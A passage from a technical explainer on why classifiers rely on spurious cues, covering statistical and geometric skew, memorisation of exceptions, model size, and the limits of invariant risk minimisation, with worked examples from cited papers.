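Every ratio in the table is below 1, so these classifiers get all four points right even if the test data reverse the correlation completely. In this dataset, statistical skew leads to errors only if the cue also becomes larger at test time. At p = 0.9 and t = 100, a reversed background cue about four times as large as in training is enough to cause errors. In richer data, a smaller reversed cue can cause errors, because some test animals have shapes closer to the boundary than any in the training set.

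### The bounds on statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues extend the result to every easy-to-learn task without geometric skew. They assume that the invariant features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority training examples. They also assume an exponential loss, weights that start at zero and infinitely small training steps. The theorem bounds the size of the cue's contribution to the score relative to that of the invariant features. In its informal version, and up to constant factors, this ratio lies between

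ln[(1 + p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5, where the groups are equally large and the first step leaves the cue's weight unchanged. They separate as the correlation strengthens. The lower bound's numerator is 0.38 at p = 0.9 and approaches ln 2, about 0.69, as p approaches 1. The upper bound's numerator is 2.2 at p = 0.9 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

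The theorem alone therefore does not determine how much a nearly perfect correlation adds to the reliance. For the four-point data, the exact solution shows that after long training the ratio is close to half of the upper expression, so the ratio also grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The value ln 2 comes from a simplified lower bound. The full theorem replaces the 1 in that bound with c = 2(2M − 1)/B² and divides the bound by M, the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example. The numerator then levels off at ln(1 + 1/c), which is 0.41 for the four-point data with B = 1. A larger cue makes c smaller and raises this limit.

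Giving the two groups equal total weight in the loss has the same effect on the first step as setting p to 0.5, so it removes statistical skew. It doesn't remove geometric skew, because the max-margin classifier stays the same. Copying majority examples adds statistical skew without changing the geometry, and Nagarajan and colleagues use this to isolate the effect of statistical skew in neural networks.

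### Memorising the exceptions

The four-point data contain only shape and background. Real inputs also contain details unique to each example, and a model can use these to classify minority examples correctly in training without learning the invariant feature.

This happens in Puli and colleagues' linear task, where each input holds the label itself, a cue of size B = 10 and 298 random noise values. After 50,000 passes over the 1,000 training examples, the training loss was about one billionth, so training had not got stuck. On new examples, the model scored about 90% on the majority group and about 30% on the minority. A model that relied more on the label feature than on the cue would have scored at least 50% on both.

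Such a model can still classify every training example correctly by using the noise. If m of the training examples are exceptions, where the cue points to the wrong class, the weights on the noise can be set to the sum of each exception's noise multiplied by its label. Each exception's margin then gains an amount proportional to d, the number of dimensions, because its own noise is part of the sum. The noise of any other example is unrelated to the sum, so its margin shifts randomly by an amount that grows only as √(md). If d is large enough compared with m, these weights correct the exceptions and barely affect the majority. They don't help with new exceptions, because the noise in those is different.

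Using the label feature alone takes a squared weight norm of 1. Using the cue for the majority takes roughly 1/B², and correcting m exceptions through noise takes roughly 4m/d when d is much larger than m. With few exceptions and many noise dimensions, the sum of these two terms is far below 1.

Puli and colleagues' theorem, that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the label feature, holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

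- the number of training examples n is above some constant,
- exceptions make up less than a tenth of them,
- d is at least C₁ m log(3n), and
- B is greater than C₂√(d/m),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%.

A corollary covers models with fewer weights than training examples. If the number of weights d is a fixed fraction τ of the number of examples n, the exceptions' share must be below both τ/(C₁ log 3n) and a tenth. The first limit shrinks slowly as n grows, so for any fixed share of exceptions the guarantee eventually stops applying.

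The theorem may not apply to the experiment. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the experiment is at the boundary of the second condition, and the third would require about 800 dimensions if C₁ were 1. The rough norm estimate also suggests that the theorem may not apply, since 4m/d is about 1.3. Puli and colleagues attribute the low test accuracy to the preference for large margins, but the model may still have been far from its max-margin limit when training stopped, so slow training could account for part of the result.

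In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare similar data with and without the noise. They make the cue five times as large and again let it agree with the label 90% of the time. Without noise, the model first learns the cue and reaches nearly perfect accuracy on the majority, then shifts towards the invariant feature because only that feature can fix the remaining errors. With noise, it memorises the exceptions instead, and the loss reaches zero before the model has learned the invariant feature.

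Their theorem gives the same contrast in the limit of infinite data and vanishing regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The classifier relies only on the invariant feature when there is no noise, but adding noise makes it predict the cue's class on every new example. The printed condition for the result with noise requires only that d be much larger than log n, which looks too weak. A d that large makes the noise of any two examples nearly unrelated, but the small overlaps add up across many exceptions, so Puli and colleagues require d to grow with the number of exceptions.

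Bayat and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations do harm when they combine with memorisation. But memorisation isn't always necessary, because a max-margin classifier can also use the spurious cue when minority examples are unusually clear. In deep networks, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small share of neurons memorises them, which would explain why accuracy on minority examples is high in training but poor in testing.

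### Why equal margins rule out the cue

A classifier that puts weight *v* on the cue gives the majority margins that are 2B*v* larger than the minority's, unless something else offsets the difference. In Puli and colleagues' data, only the noise can offset it, because the label feature adds the same amount to every margin.

The margins are all exactly equal only if the noise cancels the gap in every example. This gives n equations, one for each example, in d weights. If d is smaller than n, then because the noise is random, with probability 1 the only solution puts all the weight on the label feature. If d is larger than n, other classifiers also have equal margins, and some of them use the cue.

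The max-margin rule has no such effect, because it sets only a minimum margin. The logistic loss likewise keeps falling as margins grow, however unequal they are. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that start to rise once a margin passes a threshold. One multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, then applies the logistic loss to the product. This loss starts to rise when the margin passes about 1.28T, where T is an adjustable constant. (The paper gives this threshold as 0.278T, which is actually the maximum value of the product.) On the linear data, this loss brought test accuracy close to 100%.

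### Whether larger models rely more on the cue

If memorisation lets a model keep using the cue, we might expect a larger model to do worse on the minority. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* when they weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share, so that all groups counted equally. They overparameterised the models, which in their paper means increasing model size well past the point where training error reaches zero.

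On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the model was a linear classifier trained on random features computed from a fixed network's output. Its worst-group test error was 26.6% with 90 random features. Among models large enough to reach zero training error, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

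Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a preference for memorising fewer examples. In their simulation, the invariant feature consists of 100 very noisy numbers, and even the best classifier using only these numbers gets about 16% of examples wrong. The cue consists of 100 much less noisy numbers, but it points to the wrong class in 10% of the training data. A model that follows the invariant feature must therefore memorise about 480 of the 3,000 training examples, while one that follows the cue must memorise about 300. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Large models did better than small ones when the groups were the same size, or when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise.

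Puli and colleagues object that the invariant feature in this setting is noisy, so the result can't explain failures in tasks where that feature determines the label. They also point out that their own model still relies on the cue even though it has fewer weights than training examples.

Much of the disagreement disappears when model size is measured against the number of exceptions. Puli and colleagues' model has 300 weights for 1,000 examples, but only about 100 of them contradict the cue. The model is not overparameterised in the usual sense, but it has about three weights for each exception it needs to memorise.

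Group weighting explains another part of the harm from model size. Sagawa and colleagues found that without it, worst-group error was poor at every model size. A small model trained in the ordinary way follows the cue because the cue is usually right. With weighting, a small model that can't memorise the exceptions has a high weighted loss if it follows the cue. A large model can drive every example's loss towards zero, and for linear models the weights then have no effect on the final max-margin classifier. Larger models do worse in these experiments largely because they don't get the benefit that weighting gives small models.

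Whether overparameterisation helps or harms performance on the minority can also depend on the task. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) studies regression, where the task is to predict a number, in a simple setting with two groups. It finds that overparameterisation generally improves or stabilises performance on the minority.

### Overparameterisation as a penalty on the weights

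In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study ordinary training without group weights. Each input has an invariant part and a spurious part, and the label is a linear function of the invariant part plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace an input's invariant part with that of an unrelated input and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining covariance must come through the spurious part.

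Linear regression without a penalty on the weights has zero average reliance on the cue when there are enough examples to determine the weights uniquely. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the squared norm of the weights, makes the model rely on the cue. Suppose the invariant feature and the cue are each +1 or −1 and agree 90% of the time, and the label equals the invariant feature. Splitting the weight between the two features gives a smaller norm than putting it all on the invariant feature, so the penalty shifts some weight to the cue.

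| Ridge penalty | Weight on invariant feature | Weight on cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

As the penalty grows, the ratio approaches 0.8, the same ratio as after the first gradient step on the four-point data. Stopping early and penalising heavily both leave the weights close to the plain correlations between each feature and the label. Under very heavy penalties, Bombari and Mondelli's covariance measure falls back to zero because all the model's outputs shrink, but the relative weight on the cue keeps rising.

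Their main result on model size concerns a network whose first layer consists of N fixed random features, with only the last layer trained. When N is much larger than n, the network's predictions on new inputs approach those of linear regression with an effective penalty of

(D/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (D/N) · (λ/μ₁²).

Here D is the number of input dimensions, λ is the actual penalty, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function that the first layer applies. The first term stays positive when λ is zero, so a wide network without any penalty behaves like a penalised linear model and can rely on the cue.

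In a simulation with 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, the common tanh function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the cue. A function closer to linear gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

The network's width, N, appears only in the formula's second term, which shrinks as N grows. Once the network is wide enough, making it wider can only lower the effective penalty, so the formula doesn't imply that reliance keeps growing with width. More data per input dimension lowers the first term. The theorem assumes a squared loss, a sample size proportional to the number of input dimensions, and a first-layer function that is odd, which excludes the widely used ReLU. The theorem also doesn't cover feature learning, because the first layer never changes.

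Bombari and Mondelli also prove a result for linear regression with enough data and uncorrelated invariant features of equal variance. The penalty that gives the lowest test error on the training distribution lies in a range where the model relies on the cue and where this reliance grows with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by ordinary test error therefore selects a model that uses the cue.

### A network that learns the cue first

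LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a network that learns its features as it trains on the XOR rule. It trains on fresh examples, so it has no fixed exceptions to memorise, and any reliance on the cue must come from the order and speed of learning.

The proof assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, large batches, and a network whose width grows with the number of inputs d. The minority's share must also be much smaller than 1/log d. After on the order of log(d)/(learning rate) steps, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, where C is a constant. If the starting weights are small enough, this training time matches, up to a constant factor, the time such a network needs to learn the XOR rule without a cue.

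Both features grow exponentially at first, but the XOR feature starts from a contribution about √d times smaller. Once the cue dominates, the signal for learning the XOR rule becomes exponentially weak.

When the minority's share is constant, the cue's contribution instead stops growing near ln(p/(1 − p)), where the pulls of the two groups balance, as they do in the four-point data. The minority examples still have a high loss, so the XOR feature can keep growing. In a simplified model with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive its growth rate as 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). By their formula, an XOR feature that starts at 0.01 overtakes the cue after a time of about 13 when the minority's share is 10%, about 59 when it is 1%, and about 400 when it is 0.1%. Making the minority rarer therefore delays the XOR rule far more than it strengthens the cue.

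Their simulations with ten neurons show broadly the same pattern. When the minority was large enough, several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500, while others still encoded the cue. There is no full proof for this case yet.

### How long the minority takes to catch up

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study training on unequal groups more generally, without specifying a cue or a type of model. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part, then compare the solutions of the total loss with those of the majority part. They call the majority-only solutions stereotypical predictors because these ignore the minority entirely.

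Their theorem holds in a region of the space of weights under these assumptions:

- Both parts of the loss are smooth, and their curvature changes at a bounded rate.
- Wherever the majority loss is nearly flat, its curvature in every direction has size at least δ.
- The slope and curvature of the minority loss are at most τ, and τ is small compared with δ and the other constants.
- All solutions lie far enough inside the region.

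Each stereotypical predictor then has exactly one matching solution of the total loss, at a distance of at most 4τ/δ. τ is small when the minority share is small, so the two solutions can have nearly the same weights but treat the minority differently.

In an experiment with two classes of small photographs and a minority share of about 3%, the distance between the two solutions was only 0.6% of the norm of the weights, but a standard image network took 469 passes over the data to get from one to the other.

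Bachoc and colleagues also prove lower bounds on training time when the training path passes through a stereotypical predictor. Reaching that predictor takes at least (1/Λ) ln(δR/4τ), where Λ is the largest curvature of the total loss along the path and R is the starting distance from the final solution. Reducing the remaining distance to a fraction ε then takes at least (1/Λ) ln(1/ε).

The second bound doesn't contain the minority's share, so it doesn't prove that a rarer minority takes longer to catch up. The first bound depends only weakly on that share. In the paper's one-dimensional example, when the minority's part of the loss is a hundred times smaller, training takes about 990 steps instead of about 525 to reach the stereotypical predictor.

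These bounds also describe a different kind of slowness from statistical skew. In the one-dimensional example, each halving of the remaining distance takes the same additional time, whereas in the four-point data it takes the square of the time already spent. They differ because the exponential loss on separable data has no minimum at finite weights, so the assumptions about solutions don't apply to the four-point data.

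Group size had a stronger effect in the experiments than the bounds require. Bachoc and colleagues shrank one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and measured how much longer that class took to reach 90% training accuracy than the training set as a whole. With the class at 1% of its original size, the delay was 450% of the time the whole set took for a network with about half a million weights, and 145% for one with 42 million. At 10%, the delays were 275% and 90%. At 80%, there was no delay.

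Larger models thus caught up sooner. This need not contradict the results on worst-group error, because the rare class in this experiment isn't a group that contradicts a cue, and the delay is in training accuracy, which a large model can raise by memorising. Puli and colleagues' linear model classified every minority example in its training set correctly but still got about 70% of new ones wrong.

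## Why a spurious feature can look invariant across training environments

Geometric skew and statistical skew both arise when a model is trained on pooled data, without using which environment each example came from. Comparing environments can reveal a spurious cue if its relationship to the label changes between them, but this doesn't work for a pseudo-invariant feature. Such a feature, which may be a single cue or a combination of several, has the same relationship to the label in every training environment.

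### The IRM objective

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the comparison into a training method. They split a model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier *w*, which predicts the label from those features. With R_e for the average loss in environment *e*, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the Φ and *w* that

minimise Σ_e R_e(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

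In the earlier two-country example, this constraint rules out the background, because the best *w* puts more weight on grass in the country with the stronger correlation.

The problem has two levels because checking one Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. That is hard to do for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. Any rescaling of *w* can move into Φ, so they fixed *w* at the number 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

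Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(*w* · Φ) in *w*, at *w* = 1)² ].

For the usual losses, the slope is zero when multiplying all the predictions by any single number would not lower the loss in that environment. λ weights the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

IRM is meant to recover a predictor that depends only on the direct causes of the label. Under Arjovsky and colleagues' assumptions about how environments can differ, only such a predictor is invariant across all possible environments, and it has the lowest worst-case loss. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all possible environments if the training environments are varied enough. With *d* input dimensions and a representation of rank *r*, this takes about *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* training environments.

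The main test in *Invariant Risk Minimization* was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Each image is labelled by whether its digit is 0–4 or 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong. The colour does not match the label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% at test time. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test time. The paper's method, IRMv1, reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test time, which is close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model trained on grey images.

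IRM can still fail to remove a spurious cue if the training environments are too few or too similar, if the penalty allows predictors that the full constraint would rule out, or if the model fits the training data exactly.

### A cue that passes every test

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies the first of these failures in a model simple enough to solve. The label *y* is +1 or −1. Each feature is the sum of a mean proportional to *y* and Gaussian noise. The means of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features vary.

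Suppose two spurious features have unit noise, and their means are *y*(1, 0) in the first training environment and *y*(0, 1) in the second. Each feature on its own is plainly spurious, because it predicts the label in only one environment. But their sum divided by √2, which also has unit noise, has mean 0.71*y* in both environments.

| Environment | Means of the two features | Mean of the normalised sum | Accuracy of the sum |
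|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | *y*(1, 0) | 0.71*y* | 76% |
| Second training environment | *y*(0, 1) | 0.71*y* | 76% |
| Test environment | *y*(−1, −1) | −1.41*y* | 8% |
| Possible third training environment | *y*(1, 0.5) | 1.06*y* | 86% |
| Another possible third environment | *y*(2, −1) | 0.71*y* | 76% |

The sum is a pseudo-invariant feature. If the two labels are equally common, the sum and the label have the same joint distribution in both training environments, so the sum passes any invariance test that compares those environments. At test time, it predicts the label correctly only 8% of the time.

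IRM's objective favors using this feature. Suppose there is also an invariant feature with mean *y* and unit noise, which on its own gives 84% accuracy in every environment. Adding the pseudo-invariant sum raises accuracy to 89% in both training environments and lowers the loss. The best weights are the same in both, so the classifier still satisfies IRM's constraint. In the test environment, the contributions of the invariant feature and the sum cancel on average, and accuracy drops to 50%. The two spurious features play symmetrical roles, so ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data would give the same classifier, and the environment labels don't help IRM here.

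A model can even learn the pseudo-invariant feature instead of the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. In the example, this happens if the invariant feature's mean is below 0.71*y*.

### How many environments expose it

A third training environment with means *y*(1, 0.5) shows that the sum is not invariant. Its mean there is 1.06*y*, so a sum of 1 implies an 89% chance that the label is +1, compared with 80% in the first two environments. No other weighted combination of the two spurious features is invariant across all three environments either. With weights *a* and *b*, the means are *a*, *b* and *a* + 0.5*b* times *y*, which are equal only if *a* and *b* are both zero.

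Whether a new environment changes the pseudo-invariant feature's relation to the label depends on the direction in which its means differ from the others, not on how much they differ. Means of *y*(2, −1) are further from the first two environments than *y*(1, 0.5) is, and they even reverse the second feature's relation to the label, but the sum still has mean 0.71*y*. The pseudo-invariant feature would stay invariant across any number of environments whose means lie on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1).

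The general theorem counts equations in the same way. A combination of spurious features looks invariant if its mean, divided by the noise variance, is the same in each environment. This gives one equation per environment, and there is one unknown weight per spurious dimension. Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of spurious dimensions. For linear models with unlimited data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that

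- if E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor;
- if E > d_e, and barring coincidences such as means on a common line, every representation that satisfies the constraint and predicts anything uses invariant features only.

(The printed conditions for the second part also exclude equal noise in all environments, as in the worked example, but there the three equations give the answer directly.)

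Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the invariant features, and 99.8% with the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. When the spurious relations were reversed, IRM with up to six training environments mostly did as badly as ordinary training. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. However, its optimisation often reached the same solution as ordinary training unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

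The count may also explain why two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, where colour is the only spurious dimension. In photographs, lighting, background, camera and framing can all vary with the label, and few datasets have more environments than spurious features.

The problem is easier when the set of possible inputs is finite. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that almost any two training environments are then enough to identify all the invariances under the full IRM constraint, provided that the probabilities vary analytically with the environment's parameters. Roughly, this means that the probabilities in a small range of environments determine those in the rest. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a representation can't be tuned to the training environments as the weighted sum was.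 If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

Even after finding every invariant predictor, a learner can choose the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second, which has the lower loss there. But as θ approaches 1/3 in other environments, that predictor's loss approaches 0.50, which is no better than predicting zero for every input.

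### Nonlinear representations

More environments help less when the representation can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when the spurious ones lie near their training means, and otherwise behaves like an ordinarily trained model, which also uses the spurious features. With 100 spurious dimensions, their bound can limit the ordinary behaviour to four training examples in a million, so the IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor uses the spurious features on nearly every example. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

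The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. The construction also needs test examples in regions where the training data are sparse. Colored MNIST has no such regions, because the test images use the same two colours as the training images and only the pairing of colour with label changes. IRMv1's success on Colored MNIST is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it is little evidence that IRMv1 would work in test environments with unfamiliar backgrounds or equipment.

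### How this differs from geometric skew

Geometric skew can arise in a single environment, because it comes from the small norm needed to fit a small minority group. A pseudo-invariant feature arises when comparing the training environments doesn't expose it as spurious. It remains even with the unlimited data per environment that Rosenfeld and colleagues assume throughout. More photographs from the same two countries can reduce geometric skew if they fill out the minority group, but they can't reveal that a combination of backgrounds will behave differently in a third country.

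Pseudo-invariance and geometric skew also operate in different tasks. IRM uses the pseudo-invariant sum because the invariant feature is noisy, so extra information lowers the training loss. Nagarajan and colleagues showed geometric skew in tasks where the invariant feature determines the label, which leaves no classification errors for the sum to correct.

### When the penalty accepts too much

IRMv1 can rely on a spurious feature even when the training environments are enough to show that it is spurious. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, both equal to the label except for random errors. The first bit stands for the digit and is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The second stands for the colour and is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

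The full IRM constraint allows only two predictors here. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 0.8 or −0.8 according to the digit bit. IRMv1 with a very large λ selects a different predictor, which also depends on the colour:

| Predictor | Output when the bits agree | Output when they conflict | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | ±0.80 | ±0.80 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | ±0.94 | ±0.45 | 0.28 |
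| IRMv1 with very large λ | ±0.96 | ±0.29 | 0.38 |

(The sign always follows the digit bit, and the loss is half the squared error.)

The penalty doesn't detect the problem because it measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together would lower the loss in each environment. When the bits conflict and the digit bit is +1, the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.29. The average label for these inputs is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, so the output is too low in both, and the relation between feature and label is not invariant. When the bits agree, the output is slightly too high. The two errors cancel exactly in the slope of the loss with respect to the scale of the predictions, so the penalty is zero.

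Adding similar environments doesn't help, because the slope is a linear function of the colour bit's error rate. A predictor with zero slope at two error rates therefore has zero slope at all of them. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 would select the right predictor only if the colour bit's average error rate in training were between about 29% and 71%, a range in which colour predicts little in the pooled data.

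Solving the equations for other error rates shows that the counterexample works only if the invariant feature, the digit bit, is wrong less than about 15% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, which is why the penalty worked there. The counterexample also worsens only the loss and not the accuracy, since all three predictors in the table follow the sign of the digit bit, so each is right 90% of the time in the test environment.

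When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST images with these error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training. It did worse relative to ordinary training when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, as the two-bit model assumes. The experiments therefore show more clearly that IRMv1 loses its advantage than that it becomes worse than ordinary training.

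Raising λ can't fix the penalty, because in the two-bit example reliance on the colour grows with λ. Sampling error is also a problem. In a version with three environments, where the exact constraint does recover the digit, Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the penalty's condition exactly.

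### Low training loss hides the violation

The penalty also becomes uninformative when the cue predicts the label well in all the training environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the training losses sum to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. The bound holds because a loss that was steep near zero would fall below zero before its slope could level off. Any predictor with a low enough training loss therefore has a small penalty, whether it uses invariant or spurious features.

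They tested this on a regression task with five invariant and five spurious features. A number *s* sets the noise in the spurious features and the spread of the invariant ones. The first training environment always had *s* = 0.2, and the second had 2, 1 or 0.6. As the environments became more alike, the mean squared weight that IRMv1 put on the spurious features, which should be zero, rose from 0.205 to 0.464 and then to 0.686. The 0.205 figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.351.

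The spurious features became more accurate as the environments became more similar, so the experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and similarity. Averaging the five spurious features predicts the outcome with a mean squared error of *s*²/5, which in the second environment fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and then to 0.07. Using the invariant features alone leaves an error of 1. The theorem suggests that the accuracy of the spurious features matters in its own right. The sizes of the weights are also hard to interpret, because a predictor that averaged the spurious features would score only 0.04 on this measure.

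Yoshida and Slavakis recorded the penalty over the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data. IRMv1 had driven it almost to zero, but modified versions with larger remaining penalties were more accurate at test time. So a penalty near zero is poor evidence that a model has stopped using the spurious cue.

### When the model fits every example

A model large enough to fit all its training examples reaches this low-loss state whatever features it uses. *Malign Overfitting* proves that the difficulty is then not limited to any particular penalty. The paper's data contain an invariant signal and a spurious signal in random, perpendicular directions, with noise in every dimension. The spurious signal has strength θ, which is 1 in the first training environment and another value in the second. The paper defines the robust error as the highest error over all θ between −1 and 1.

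The theorem covers any two samples of more than 65 examples each and any required margin up to a limit that shrinks with the total sample size. If θ in the second environment isn't too negative, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which the following hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- a method that doesn't have to fit every training example finds a classifier with a robust error as low as desired;
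- classifiers that fit every training example with the required margin exist, and a simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, is one of them;
- any classifier that a learning method derives from the data and that fits every example with the required margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

The proof relies on the data having many dimensions. Any part of the classifier that is not a combination of training examples points in an essentially random direction relative to the two signals, so it barely affects predictions for new examples. The rest of the classifier is a weighted sum of training examples. Noise makes these examples nearly perpendicular to each other, so each one needs some weight of its own to reach the required margin. The examples from the first environment all contain the spurious signal, so their weights add up to a large reliance on it. Examples from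 the second environment could cancel this reliance only if they contained a strong enough spurious signal of the opposite sign.

The required margin can be arbitrarily small, so the result isn't limited to max-margin classifiers. But a smaller margin generally requires a stronger spurious signal relative to the invariant one. The theorem also shows only that unfavourable settings exist, not that every large model is in one.

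In a simulation with 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second, IRMv1 and four other methods for learning invariance outperformed ordinary training in low dimensions. Above roughly 100 dimensions, they fitted the whole training set, and their advantage faded as dimensions were added. IRMv1 eventually became almost indistinguishable from ordinary training. The successful method fitted one classifier per environment, then combined their two outputs under an invariance penalty. This second stage has only two weights, too few to fit every example.

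*Malign Overfitting* reports the same pattern on Waterbirds, using a penalty on the difference in missed positives between water and land backgrounds. The penalty narrowed this difference only while the linear model had fewer than about 1,000 random features, the number at which it could fit the training set. In the two-stage method, the penalty narrowed the difference by 20% on average at every model size.

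Both this failure and geometric skew arise in models that separate a finite training set. Geometric skew explains why the max-margin rule favours the cue, but this theorem applies to every rule that separates the data with some margin, including rules that are given each example's environment.

### Identifiable but hard to find

Even with varied environments and enough data, a practical algorithm may not find the invariant feature. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct tasks in which one direction in the input is both invariant and predictive. Exhaustive search finds this direction using a number of samples polynomial in the problem's size, but the search takes exponential time. If an assumption about a simpler problem holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the direction, even approximately, from the same data.

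That simpler problem is to find a hidden direction that predicts the label using only a few of many input coordinates. Zhou and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it in the relevant range. They motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, which researchers widely believe to be hard. The task there is to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network. They state that their assumption doesn't follow from existing results on planted cliques, so the barrier depends on the assumption.

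The construction adds one spurious coordinate to this hard problem, equal to the label times a factor that differs between environments, plus noise, and it needs only two environments. The spurious coordinate is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the predictive direction among the other coordinates is still hard, and would be just as hard without the spurious feature. The theorem therefore shows that learning the invariant feature can be infeasible even when the spurious one is easy to detect.

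Zhou and colleagues also propose a measure of environment diversity, γ. For a given value of the invariant features, they average each spurious coordinate within each environment and find the coordinate whose average differs most between environments. γ is the root mean square of this largest difference over the values of the invariant features. In a regression model where the spurious features are multiples of the label, the number of samples needed per environment grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it.

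The paper notes that a large γ is not enough. The 1/γ² result also requires variation in every spurious direction. In the worked example above, both spurious features change a great deal between the two environments, but their sum doesn't change at all. Zhou and colleagues check for this with a matrix built from the differences between the environments' means, whose smallest eigenvalue measures the variation in the least varied direction. For the means (1, 0) and (0, 1), that eigenvalue is 0, and the corresponding direction is the pseudo-invariant sum. Adding a third environment with mean (1, 0.5) raises the eigenvalue to about 0.23. The matrix can have full rank only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the same count that Rosenfeld and colleagues reached.

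On Colored MNIST with γ = 0.4, test accuracy depended strongly on the amount of data:

| Training images | Grey images | IRM | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with the original ones, because 93% would be impossible if a quarter of the labels were wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model trained on grey images receives a different input, so its lead doesn't prove that finding the invariant feature is computationally hard. Four times as much data nearly closes the gap, which suggests that the problem is a shortage of samples instead.

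They also varied the diversity γ, which in this experiment is the difference between environments in how often the colour disagrees with the label. As γ rose from 0 to 0.8, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%. The accuracy of ordinary training, which ignores environments, rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. If two equally large environments differ by 80 percentage points, the colour must disagree with the label in 40 to 60% of the pooled images, which makes it nearly useless as a cue. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from a weaker cue in the pooled data, not from IRM's comparison of environments. IRM's lead over ordinary training was 7 points at γ = 0, where the environments had no such difference for IRM to use, and 8 points at γ = 0.8.

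## Simulations that vary how predictive and how available a cue is

To measure how a model's reliance on a cue depends on the cue's predictiveness and its ease of extraction, researchers generate artificial data in which they can set each property separately. Hermann and colleagues did this with two features, calling the more predictive one "core" and the other the "shortcut". Their simulation has only one environment, so "core" does not imply that the feature is invariant.

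### How the generator works

The generator builds each example in five steps.

1. It picks a label, +1 or −1.
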